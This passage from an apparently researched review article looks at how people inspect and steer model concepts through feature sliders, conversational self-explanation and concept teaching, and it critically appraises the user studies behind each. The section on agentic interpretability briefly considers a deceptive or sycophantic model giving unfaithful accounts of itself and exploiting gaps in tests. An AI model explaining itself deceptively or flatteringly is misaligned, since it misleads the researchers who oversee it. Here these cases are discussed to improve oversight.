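Monitor uses the model's own neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features. A language model describes what activates each neuron, and Steinhardt rates these descriptions as equal to or slightly better than human ones. Many researchers avoid single neurons because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Steinhardt co-wrote, reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder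 features, and this makes using neurons look more reasonable.

In one example, a user asks Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, and it picks 9.11. Monitor groups the active neurons by description and highlights clusters that seem out of place, in this case ones related to the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. When the user suppresses these clusters and asks again, Llama answers 9.8.

Llama may have treated the numbers as dates or verses, which would make 9.11 the "later" one, since 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The edit supports part of this explanation. The prompt and the model's weights stayed the same, so suppressing those neurons must have changed the answer.

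However, the edit doesn't show that the neurons' descriptions explain their effect. The neurons might respond to any pair of numbers separated by a dot or colon, of which dates and verses are just the most common examples. In that case, "Bible verses" would accurately describe the texts that activate them but would be misleading about the error.

The question also has only two likely answers, so many kinds of disruption could turn a wrong answer into a right one. If Llama gives 9.11 a 55% chance and 9.8 a 45% chance, a small change is enough to reverse their order. A researcher could check for this by suppressing equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions. If the answer changed just as often, there would be no reason to think the clusters in particular caused the error.

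The edit could also have replaced one bad rule with another, such as always choosing the number with fewer digits. Llama would then correctly choose 9.8 over 9.11, but wrongly choose 9.8 over 9.91. Testing many pairs, including some in which the longer number is bigger, would show whether the edit had improved Llama's comparison of decimals, which a single corrected answer can't show.

### Eight specialists debug an image model

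In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied how specialists reason when they can test an explanation by editing features. They interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who were debugging CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions. Only one had used steering before.

The participants worked with SemanticLens, a web tool that lists the sparse autoencoder features active on a picture. Each feature comes with a label, example images and an attribution, which estimates how much it contributed to the model's answer:

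attribution = a × (∂y/∂a)

Here a is the feature's activation, y is the model's score for an answer, and ∂y/∂a is how quickly the score rises as the activation rises. If the activation is 4 and the score rises by 0.5 per unit, the attribution is 2. Switching the feature off should then lower the score by 2, provided that the rate stays constant. An attribution therefore amounts to a prediction about an edit, and users can check it by changing the activation and running the model again:

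a′ = a(1 + m)

The slider sets m between −1 and 1. A value of −1 removes the feature, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 1 doubles its activation. In an example from the paper, a feature labelled "woman" had an activation of 3.3 on a picture that CLIP had classified as a nurse. Setting m to −1 reduced the activation to 0.

Each interview lasted about 40 minutes and included two tasks with two pictures each. In the first task, visible text overrode what the picture showed, so CLIP could call a banana a zebra. In the second, replacing a man with a woman moved CLIP's answer towards a lower-status job. Participants knew the correct answers. For each task, they first looked at the attributions alone, and the researchers enabled the sliders once participants had begun to form an idea of the cause or were stuck.

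| Outcome | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the failure | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the answer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

All participants corrected both failures, even those who had not found the cause. Participant P7 succeeded on the first task after four attempts without recognising that the text was the problem. P2 noticed the text but didn't identify the feature responsible, and instead raised features related to bananas and cities until CLIP predicted "Banana" and "Berlin". Edits like this can produce the right answer without revealing why the model was wrong.

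Seven participants suppressed a suspect feature, which is a better test of cause. If suppressing the text feature removes the error, that feature was helping to produce it. Labarta and colleagues point out that the interface may have encouraged this strategy, because it ranked features by their contribution to the wrong answer.

The sliders also seemed to change how participants argued. With attributions alone, all eight looked for connections between features and answers. Once they had the sliders, all eight completed at least one test, and six stated a hypothesis first. One called the result "a proof for the hypothesis", which was too strong. But five mentioned limits to their conclusions without being asked, such as the possibility that changing one feature also affects others.

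Their reasons for trusting the explanations changed too. Before using the sliders, two people expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterwards, six people based their trust on how CLIP had responded to their edits. Three also made their trust conditional on further checks, such as results on a full test set.

Seeing the model respond to an edit is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. But the study can't show that the sliders caused the shift, because participants always used them after seeing the attributions, when they had also had more practice. It also leaves open whether participants would lower their trust in a bad explanation, because the researchers chose failures with known causes and every participant eventually succeeded.

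Only one participant, P8, understood that the slider multiplies a feature's activation. Four others thought it adjusted the model's weights, one thought of it as finetuning, and another as a contrast between concepts. People can evidently use the slider without understanding it, but the misunderstanding could lead them to expect too much from a successful edit. Changing the weights would affect every picture that CLIP processes afterwards, whereas the slider changes one feature's activation for one picture.

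### Why one corrected picture isn't a corrected model

Developers could apply the same edit to every picture, but it might then cause more errors than it fixes. Suppose that visible text misleads a model on 100 pictures out of 1,000. Suppressing the text feature everywhere corrects 60 of them but causes new mistakes on 72 (8%) of the other 900, perhaps because the model needs to read street signs and shop names. The model then makes 12 more mistakes overall, but developers who tested only the misleading pictures would see only the 60 corrections.

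An edit may also miss other causes of the same failure. If suppressing the "woman" feature changes CLIP's answer from "assistant" to "chief executive", the feature contributed to the first answer. On another picture, CLIP might give the same biased answer because of features for hair or clothing. Suppressing the "woman" feature also has no effect on pictures where it is inactive.

Three participants said that correcting individual answers doesn't show that a correction generalises, and three worried about side effects on other features. P8 suggested showing a global score next to each edit, so that users could decide whether a local correction was worth its wider side effects. This is a good idea because users would see the score when a successful edit is most persuasive.

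The issue is most serious in medicine. Labarta and colleagues also demonstrate the tool on a model for skin lesions, which misclassified a melanoma after someone placed the word "regular" over the picture. Suppressing a feature that responds to text restored the correct diagnosis. Before relying on the edited model, a hospital would still need to know how it performs on ordinary pictures, including those with rulers or other markings. P5 thought using such corrections where lives are at stake would be "too uncertain".

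The tasks were also easier than much real debugging. Participants could often guess the cause from the picture because the text and the person's gender were visible. P3 asked for a problem that they "genuinely could not" figure out on their own. Labarta and colleagues agree that they still need to test failures whose causes aren't visible, such as a model's reliance on texture. They also cite earlier work in which only about 10% to 15% of CLIP's sparse autoencoder features had meaningful steering effects, so a specialist may find the right feature and still be unable to test it by steering.

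### Studies of whether the tools are usable

The evaluations of ConceptViz and SAEfarer mainly measured whether people liked the tools and could work with them. Li and colleagues recruited 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science, all with some knowledge of sparse autoencoders. After a 20-minute introduction, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then spent 20 minutes exploring a concept of their choice, such as food or history, before filling in a questionnaire and giving an interview.

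On a five-point scale, the students' average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and their willingness to use the tool again. They gave the steering view an average of 4.58 for letting them see a feature's effect on the output. One student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to reveal anything meaningful.

These ratings support the design, but Li and colleagues also say that ConceptViz helps researchers build more accurate mental models, which the study didn't test. They don't report how well the students' chosen features matched negative emotions, and no group did the same task with another tool. They could fairly easily have also shown students new sentences and asked which would activate the feature they had chosen.

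SAEfarer, the notebook tool described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows what specialists can learn without editing. It uses a dictionary of 6,144 features to examine a classifier that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science or technology. Users can rank features by a particular kind of mistake, for example to find those that are often active when the classifier labels a technology story as business.

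Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. Besides exploring the news classifier, they practised on another model, answered questions to check that they could read the charts, and gave an interview. Their scores on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored out of 100, ranged from 70 to 90 and averaged 79, which counts as "good".

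The interviews were more informative than the score. Participants found features that were active on many misclassified articles, but the tool showed only short snippets, so they couldn't always tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled in the dataset. A feature could also respond differently when someone copied a snippet into the test box, because its activation had depended on words outside the snippet. Most participants wanted to see all the features active on one text, which the tool didn't offer.

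SAEfarer doesn't let users change a feature, and its developers acknowledge that its rankings show correlation rather than cause. Suppose a feature for technology companies is active on many misclassified articles. It might push the classifier towards "business", or it might be active on stories about company profits that are hard to classify anyway. Suppressing the feature and measuring the error rate again would help distinguish these explanations. If the errors remained, the feature would still help identify difficult articles, but removing it wouldn't repair the classifier.

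### What a missing correlation can show

The students in these two studies already knew about sparse autoencoders. ELIA, a 2026 web application, is designed to make similar analyses accessible to people without that background. It presents several kinds of analysis, including circuit diagrams, and uses an AI model to write an explanation of each chart.

In a small user study of ELIA, participants preferred interactive displays to static ones. Their comprehension scores did not correlate significantly with their previous experience of language models, which ELIA's developers took as a sign that the tool had lowered barriers for less experienced users.

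This is weak evidence for that claim, because a small study can easily miss a real relationship. With 20 participants, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true correlation between experience and comprehension were 0.4, a study of that size would miss it more often than not. If the study found a correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.59, which includes both a modest advantage for beginners and a large one for experienced users.

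Even a correlation between experience and score known to be close to zero wouldn't show that the tool had lowered any barriers. Beginners and experienced users would also score similarly if the questions were so easy that nearly everyone answered correctly, or so hard that nearly everyone guessed. The correlation could also be small because most participants had similar experience. And if it would have been just as small without the AI-written explanations, they wouldn't be the reason for it.

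Testing a claim about lowered barriers requires a comparison. Researchers could recruit beginners and experienced users, then randomly give half of each group the charts with explanations and the other half the charts alone. If experienced users outscored beginners by 20 percentage points with the charts alone but by only 5 points with the explanations, that would support the claim. The gap would have to narrow because beginners did better, not because experienced users did worse. Detecting such a difference reliably would require far more than 20 people.

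## Can a model help people understand it?

Users of a feature browser have to work out what to look for, and someone who doesn't know which of 400,000 features matters may never find it. A language model could do some of this work itself by asking people what they already know and explaining the rest. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed this as a research programme but did not test it with users, so the evidence comes from experiments on parts of the idea.

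### The model as a teacher

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model take the initiative in explaining itself over a conversation of several turns. The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to choose explanations that gradually give the user a better mental model of it. The tracking can be implicit, as when a chatbot remembers that someone has never studied physics, or the model can keep an organised record of what the user has and hasn't grasped.

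Suppose a teacher marks essays with a language model and wants to know what earns a high mark. She guesses that spelling matters most. The model shows her a vivid essay full of spelling mistakes and a dull one without any, and she predicts which would get the higher mark. She wrongly picks the dull one, so the model shows her more pairs that differ only in style. She can then test what she has learned by predicting the marks of new essays. Kim and colleagues suggest much the same test for a person who wants to learn what a model counts as a good response.

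Kim and colleagues contrast this conversational approach with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals. Inspection doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, and it usually produces something that several people can check, such as a heatmap or a circuit diagram. A conversation leaves only a transcript, so they suggest that the model write a summary report at the end. They also accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and they think inspection may be better for high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for hidden goals.

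Researchers could also combine the two by suppressing or amplifying parts of the model while it explains what is changing, much as brain surgeons talk to a patient who is awake. The paper calls this "open-model surgery". A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the edits revealed. But the edited model also writes the explanation, so if a researcher raised its sycophancy and asked what had changed, it might agree with whatever the researcher seemed to expect. Asking the same question after a pretend edit would help expose this.

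### How far to believe the teacher

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that the user's questions become part of the method, so the explanation depends on how the conversation goes. Two people may get different accounts of the same model, and other researchers will struggle to reproduce either account or to work out which part of the conversation caused the difference. The model may also explain itself fluently without describing the computation behind its answer, or make things up.

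Kim and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their 2025 paper. They say that the human role makes controlled comparisons exceptionally difficult, and that models often don't know why they behave as they do. For the second problem, they suggest that the person and the model can investigate together. The person asks what the model would do in various hypothetical cases, and the two of them look for a pattern in the results.

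Dependence on the path seems the lesser problem. A human teacher's lessons also vary from pupil to pupil, but researchers can still compare teaching methods by assigning pupils at random and giving them all the same exam. Here the exam would test how well people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. It would also reveal many unfaithful explanations, because people who had learned a false account of the model should make worse predictions. But it would miss false accounts of behaviour it doesn't cover, and a deceptive model could exploit that.

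Such exams are expensive, so Kim and colleagues propose using language models as stand-in learners while developing a method. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution, since explanations helped their model judges far more than they helped people.

Adapting explanations to the user could also make them less accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that what a model infers about its user can affect its behaviour in unwanted ways, and cite the TalkTuner study, in which changing a chatbot's estimate of its user could change the facts it gave. A model might similarly give a simpler but less accurate explanation of itself to someone it had classified as poorly educated. Users would be more likely to notice this if they could see what the model had inferred about them, as they can in TalkTuner.

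### Asking questions instead of searching a dashboard

An earlier experiment tested a system that converses with users but doesn't teach them. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built a system that answers typed questions about a separate model, such as one that predicts diabetes from a table of patient data. TalkToModel can refer back to earlier questions, but it doesn't track what the user understands.

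A language model translates a user's question into a short program. The software runs this program and puts the results into a prewritten template. In one example, a user asks how a diabetes model's predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index were 10 points higher. The software changes the data, reruns the model and reports that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

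The language model doesn't write the answer, so it can't produce a made-up one, but it can translate the question incorrectly. The best translator produced exactly the right program for 76.8% of a set of test questions about diabetes. The software also tries several methods for ranking the patient attributes by importance. It slightly alters the attributes that each method ranks highest, and uses the method for which this changes the prediction most.

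Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people who had studied it at graduate level. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with a popular point-and-click dashboard, in random order. They could choose "could not determine", although both tools could supply every answer.

| Group and outcome | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
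|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers got about 49% of the questions right with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, counting unanswered questions as wrong. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

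This is a large improvement in finding facts about a model. Slack and colleagues conclude that TalkToModel also helps people understand a model's predictions much better than existing systems do, but the study didn't test this. Participants had the tool open throughout, and a typical question asked whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. Someone could type in each question, copy the answer and still not know what the model would predict for the next patient. Much of the dashboard's disadvantage came from two questions about the most important attributes for a single prediction, which took several steps to answer on the dashboard and accounted for almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with it.

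Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Only 7 of the 13 people with machine-learning training agreed, even though every answer they gave using it was correct. One said they would "almost always rather look at the data" than get an answer within seconds.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, can't produce language, but researchers have tried to teach people what it learned. It became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, so it may represent ideas that human players lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched its activations for such ideas. The concepts found this way are unnamed and are represented only by concept vectors.

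AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with others it had rejected, on the assumption that some concept explained the choice. They looked for a vector v that satisfied this condition at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen and rejected continuations. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the chosen continuation, and (2, 1) and then (1, 5) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0) meets the condition because it gives scores of 3 and 4 for the chosen continuation and 2 and 1 for the rejected one. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second step, where the chosen continuation scores 2 and the rejected one scores 5. The method favours vectors with few non-zero numbers, and it reverses the condition for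 concepts that a good plan avoids.

To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move. They first tested whether each concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept if this student then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce its vector better than activations from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts survived. Passing the second filter doesn't prove that no player has had the idea, and the researchers acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

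Four grandmasters, all with world championship titles, took part in the study. Each worked on three or four concepts, usually with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. Finally, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

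| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king so much that White could later safely sacrifice the queen. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

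Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If every change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain may still be statistically significant, but it is much less certain than reported.

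The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The solutions often go against normal chess principles, so the players may have learned to look for surprising moves without learning the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players look for non-obvious moves anyway. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared training on a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the random positions helped much less. A similar test on people would show whether the concepts mattered. The researchers rightly call the study a proof of concept.

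The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what the players had learned. On one concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, a player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but considered and rejected it in a final-round puzzle because the opponent could try to keep the extra material.

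The grandmasters could only read AlphaZero's continuations. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. This seems promising, since people in Cheng and colleagues' admissions study learned more when they could change the inputs. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that also talks to players, identifies what they don't understand and designs puzzles to address those gaps.

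### New words for a model's concepts

Most people would find it easier to discuss a concept if it had a name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers train only the new word's embedding and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example consists of a question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap, and a reply that shows the concept. The trained embedding works rather like a concept vector that users can insert by typing a word.

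Researchers trained words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers, and tested them on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how far it moved Gemma's replies from normal (0%) toward the training examples (100%). The average was 92%. The word for flattery scored 103%, so its replies were slightly more flattering than the examples, while the word for long answers scored only 36%.

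On five more complex concepts from AxBench, the new words did about as well as instructions in ordinary English, so they add little control over concepts that people can already describe. They may be more useful for concepts that have no ordinary name. For example, the researchers trained a word for replies that are more probable than a reference reply under Gemini, a stronger model. Prompts with the new word produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts that contained five examples instead.

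Users can also ask the model what a new word means. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as indicating "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although it had been trained only on examples. To check such descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues replaced the word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the replies changed in the same way. Full descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, and the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

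Gemma may describe its new words less well than the 83% suggests. Gemini wrote the full descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. If those answers were flattering, Gemini could have noticed that without any description from Gemma. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with a word that made Gemma overuse "like".

The check also measures only whether replies show the target concept. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, but its instructions were to reply with things like a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, so a high score doesn't show that the description captured what the new word meant to Gemma.

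Some descriptions work on models but would mislead people. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to make Gemma give one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, its list included "lack". They then asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini's answers also became much shorter, although it had never encountered the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Because of them, descriptions need testing with people as well as models, but the main experiments relied on word and sentence counts and a language model's ratings. A simple study could show people a description and two replies, and ask which reply the new word produced.

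Natural language autoencoders, which Neuronpedia added in 2026, offer another way to put a model's concepts into words. Their compressed form is a passage of text. One part describes the model's activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must carry a lot of information about the activations.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that people will understand the text correctly. If the part that writes the text used "lack" to mean brevity, the part that reads it could learn to interpret the word that way too, and a human reader would be misled. Researchers could test whether the text helps people by showing it to them before the model replies and asking them to predict the reply. A comparison group would predict the reply from the conversation alone.

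## How should editing interfaces be designed, and who should control them?

Someone has to decide which concepts appear on the screen, what to call them and who may change them, even if the model helps to explain itself. Studies support showing people a small number of concepts, but researchers have tested few other design choices separately. Who should hold the controls depends more on values than on experiments. Most chatbot users currently have no such controls.

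### How many concepts to show

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people online and gave each ten pictures of scenes, such as bedrooms. Three groups saw explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These groups marked each concept as present or absent in each picture, and the interface used their marks to calculate a score for each of four possible scenes. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

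| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 seconds | 27.5 seconds | 46.2 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Correct predictions of the model's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People with 32 concepts spent about 1.4 seconds on each, compared with 2.2 seconds for people with eight, so they may have missed more because they were hurrying.

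For the concept groups, the researchers took the scene with the highest score as each person's prediction. They had chosen only pictures on which correct marks would lead to the model's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have been 100% accurate. Mistakes in recognising concepts therefore lowered accuracy by about 36 percentage points. An explanation that matches the model perfectly can still fail if people can't recognise the concepts it refers to.

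Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the model's answers each one could account for. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts received 82% of the choices, and those with 64 received 6%. Ramaswamy's team recommends a limit of 32, although recognition and speed were both best with eight. The evidence for that exact limit is weak, because nobody tested recognition above 32 and participants had no option between 32 and 64.

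These participants only had to read the concepts. Using controls takes more effort. *GANSlider* found that each additional slider added to people's work, so a panel can probably display more concepts than it lets people edit. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, a 2025 design poster, argues that existing steering tools overwhelm lay users with too many things to steer. Its designers found that lay users got the most value from creating a persona for a particular purpose, so they simplified the controls around that use and showed replies side by side for comparison. Their evidence comes from user testing during design, which is better at finding what confuses people than at measuring what they learn.

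### Who names the concepts

A concept's name depends on the data used to label it as well as on the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, using a different collection of pictures each time, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. One neuron was labelled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second.

Ramaswamy's team also built two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If an interface used both vectors for a concept, two gauges could both look accurate while two sliders pushed the model in almost unrelated directions. Developers should therefore tell users what data a concept came from. The team recommends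 data similar to the model's training data.

The team also advises against concepts that are harder for a network to learn than the answer they are supposed to explain. In one explanation of the answer "bathroom", all five main concepts, including "shower" and "bathtub", were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than showers probably doesn't identify the room by finding the shower first.

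Language models now write many of the labels. Goodfire had Claude label the features of Llama-3-8B for a public demo, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Claude had trouble labeling many of the most influential features because they are often active on punctuation or on markers that structure the conversation. It described the punctuation and missed what the feature recorded about the surrounding text. Someone searching by label could easily overlook some of the most powerful controls.

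Users can also name concepts themselves, as 5 of the 16 participants did in Mallavarapu and Gu's study of DimSteer. This fills gaps in the list but doesn't guarantee an accurate slider, because a language model has to interpret the name. A writer who types "professional" might get a slider that makes the text stiff. Showing the examples behind a label would help the writer notice the mismatch.

Developers can test a concept's name before showing it to users by asking two people to apply it independently and checking whether they agree. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, agreement was lower on email concepts than on sparrow concepts, which should have been a warning about names like "operational tone".

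### Single features or groups

A slider that controls a single feature may be able to produce a behaviour but not prevent it. Goodfire often found several "echo" features that responded to similar inputs. Strengthening one was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour frequently required weakening more than one. Goodfire suggests that later parts of the model may restore a single feature after someone suppresses it.

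That favours groups, at least for suppression, but a group can do damage that none of its features does alone. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports three features that together put meaningless codes into recipes. The size of the change to the activations doesn't fully explain the codes. They appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three features, but in only 6 of 2,400 when the researchers distorted the activations by the same amount in random directions. Developers therefore need to test each group as a whole, including on tasks that seem unrelated to it.

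For most users, one labelled slider for each group of features, with a single limit on its strength, seems best. Specialists would also need to open a group and edit its individual features, because they want to know which one caused an effect.

### When interaction becomes overwhelming

Even a small panel can confuse people if too much changes at once. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, interviewed 24 people while they used mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Participants differed in how much they knew about birds and machine learning, though all had academic or research affiliations. The explanations were heatmaps, bar charts of concepts, or image regions from the training pictures. Each kind had a static version and three interactive ones:

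- With filtering, a slider hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- With overlays, pointing at part of the explanation brought up the name or location of the matching part of the bird.
- With counterfactuals, six menus changed the bird itself, for example from a red wing to a blue one, and the prediction and explanation updated.

Participants had about two minutes to explore each of the 12 explanations, then named the most and least important parts of the bird. Eighteen liked the overlays, which participants generally ranked above the static versions and the counterfactuals. Twelve said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming.

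Twelve people found the counterfactuals overwhelming. Six menus with two options each produce 2⁶ = 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change several parts of the explanation. Eleven people struggled to separate the effects of their edits. Most handled this by changing one thing at a time and switching it back before trying the next, as they did in 61 of the 72 trials.

Yet 20 of the 24 participants found counterfactuals useful for understanding how the model reasoned, and six used them to correct their misreading of a static explanation. Only the most tiring version let people see the model respond. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between versions, and people never had to predict the classifier's answers, so the study can't show which version helped them understand it best.

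Panigrahi and colleagues recommend a default view that makes sense without any interaction, controls that don't depend on each other, and a limited range of edits and results. They suggest an interface might allow only one edit at a time. This fits how people worked, but a strict rule would hide harmful combinations like the three features that spoiled the recipes. A better design would start with single edits and let experienced users combine them. The advice also needs testing on concept sliders, because these participants edited the picture rather than anything inside the model.

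### Showing what an edit does

A slider's label can't tell users how strong an edit is or what else it will change. Designers have several ways to convey this, but user studies provide little evidence about any one of them:

| Design element | What it tells the user | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | What each end of the slider does | *GANSlider* tested previews separately: fewer actions, no clear gain in speed or accuracy |
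| Highlighted changes or side-by-side outputs | What changed, including side effects | 13 of 16 people opened DimSteer's highlighting, but its effect is unknown |
| Visible strength range | How far an edit can safely go | Only as part of a whole tool |
| Undo or reset | How to get back to the unedited version | Only as part of a whole tool |
| Reliability warning | When to doubt a reading | None so far |

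DimSteer has all of these except the warning, and Mallavarapu and Gu tested them together. The prompt-only version in their study also highlighted changes, and 11 people used the highlighting there, so comparing the two versions can't isolate the effect of highlighting.

Undo requires more than resetting a slider, because a chatbot that varies its replies may write something new at the same setting. DimSteer avoids this by saving finished drafts, so an old setting brings back the old text. In a conversation, undo also has to remove the replies the model wrote while steered.

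The strength range needs to show more than raw numbers. Bhalla and colleagues tried strengths from 10 to 15,000, and a user has no way of knowing which of these would have only a small effect. Goodfire set the range for each feature from its highest activation in the labelled examples, so a feature that had reached 8 would have a slider from −8 to 8. The negative half is artificial, because the autoencoder never produces negative values by itself. An interface could shade that half to show that it lies outside the model's normal range.

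To warn users that a reading is unreliable, an interface needs evidence other than the reading itself. DimSteer tags each slider with the share of variation among the model's drafts that it accounts for. Mallavarapu and Gu stress that this share isn't a confidence score, but users might well mistake it for one. A slider could account for most of the variation and still have the wrong label.

An interface could warn users when two probes trained on different data disagree. It could also warn them when vocabulary variety drops sharply, which revealed damage that the usual checks had missed in the steering-grid study. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting side effects before an edit.

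The warnings need testing too. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes checking faithfulness measures on explanations built from random concepts, which should score lower than real ones. Earlier measures failed this check. An interface that relied on one of them could mark a meaningless reading as trustworthy, which would be worse than having no warning.

### Who can build and use these tools

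Concept controls require access to a model's activations, so most of the user studies of chatbots and writing tools used small open models. Users of leading commercial chatbots can only send and receive text, and outside researchers usually have no more access than that.

Even existing tools can disappear. In 2024 Goodfire released a demo that let people chat with Llama-3-8B and change its features, but by February 2026 it had deprecated both the demo and its API, which let other software use its features. The interface in the 2025 design poster ran on Goodfire's Ember API. The interface's code is public, but anyone who wants to repeat the tests will probably need another way to steer the model.

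By October 2026 there was no clear sign that any leading provider let its users edit concepts inside a model. ChatGPT has settings that look similar, for qualities such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. OpenAI announced them on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each has three options, "more", "default" and "less", but the reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders. OpenAI writes on its help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* that ChatGPT "will try to follow that style". This wording suggests an instruction to the model rather than an edit to its activations, so the settings probably teach users little about its internal concepts.

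*Steerable Chatbots*, which Google lists among its research publications, describes an experiment with 14 people, not a product. Smaller companies have gone further toward offering products, but the chatbot based on the model in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) was still an invitation-only preview in June.

### Private guesses and flattering displays

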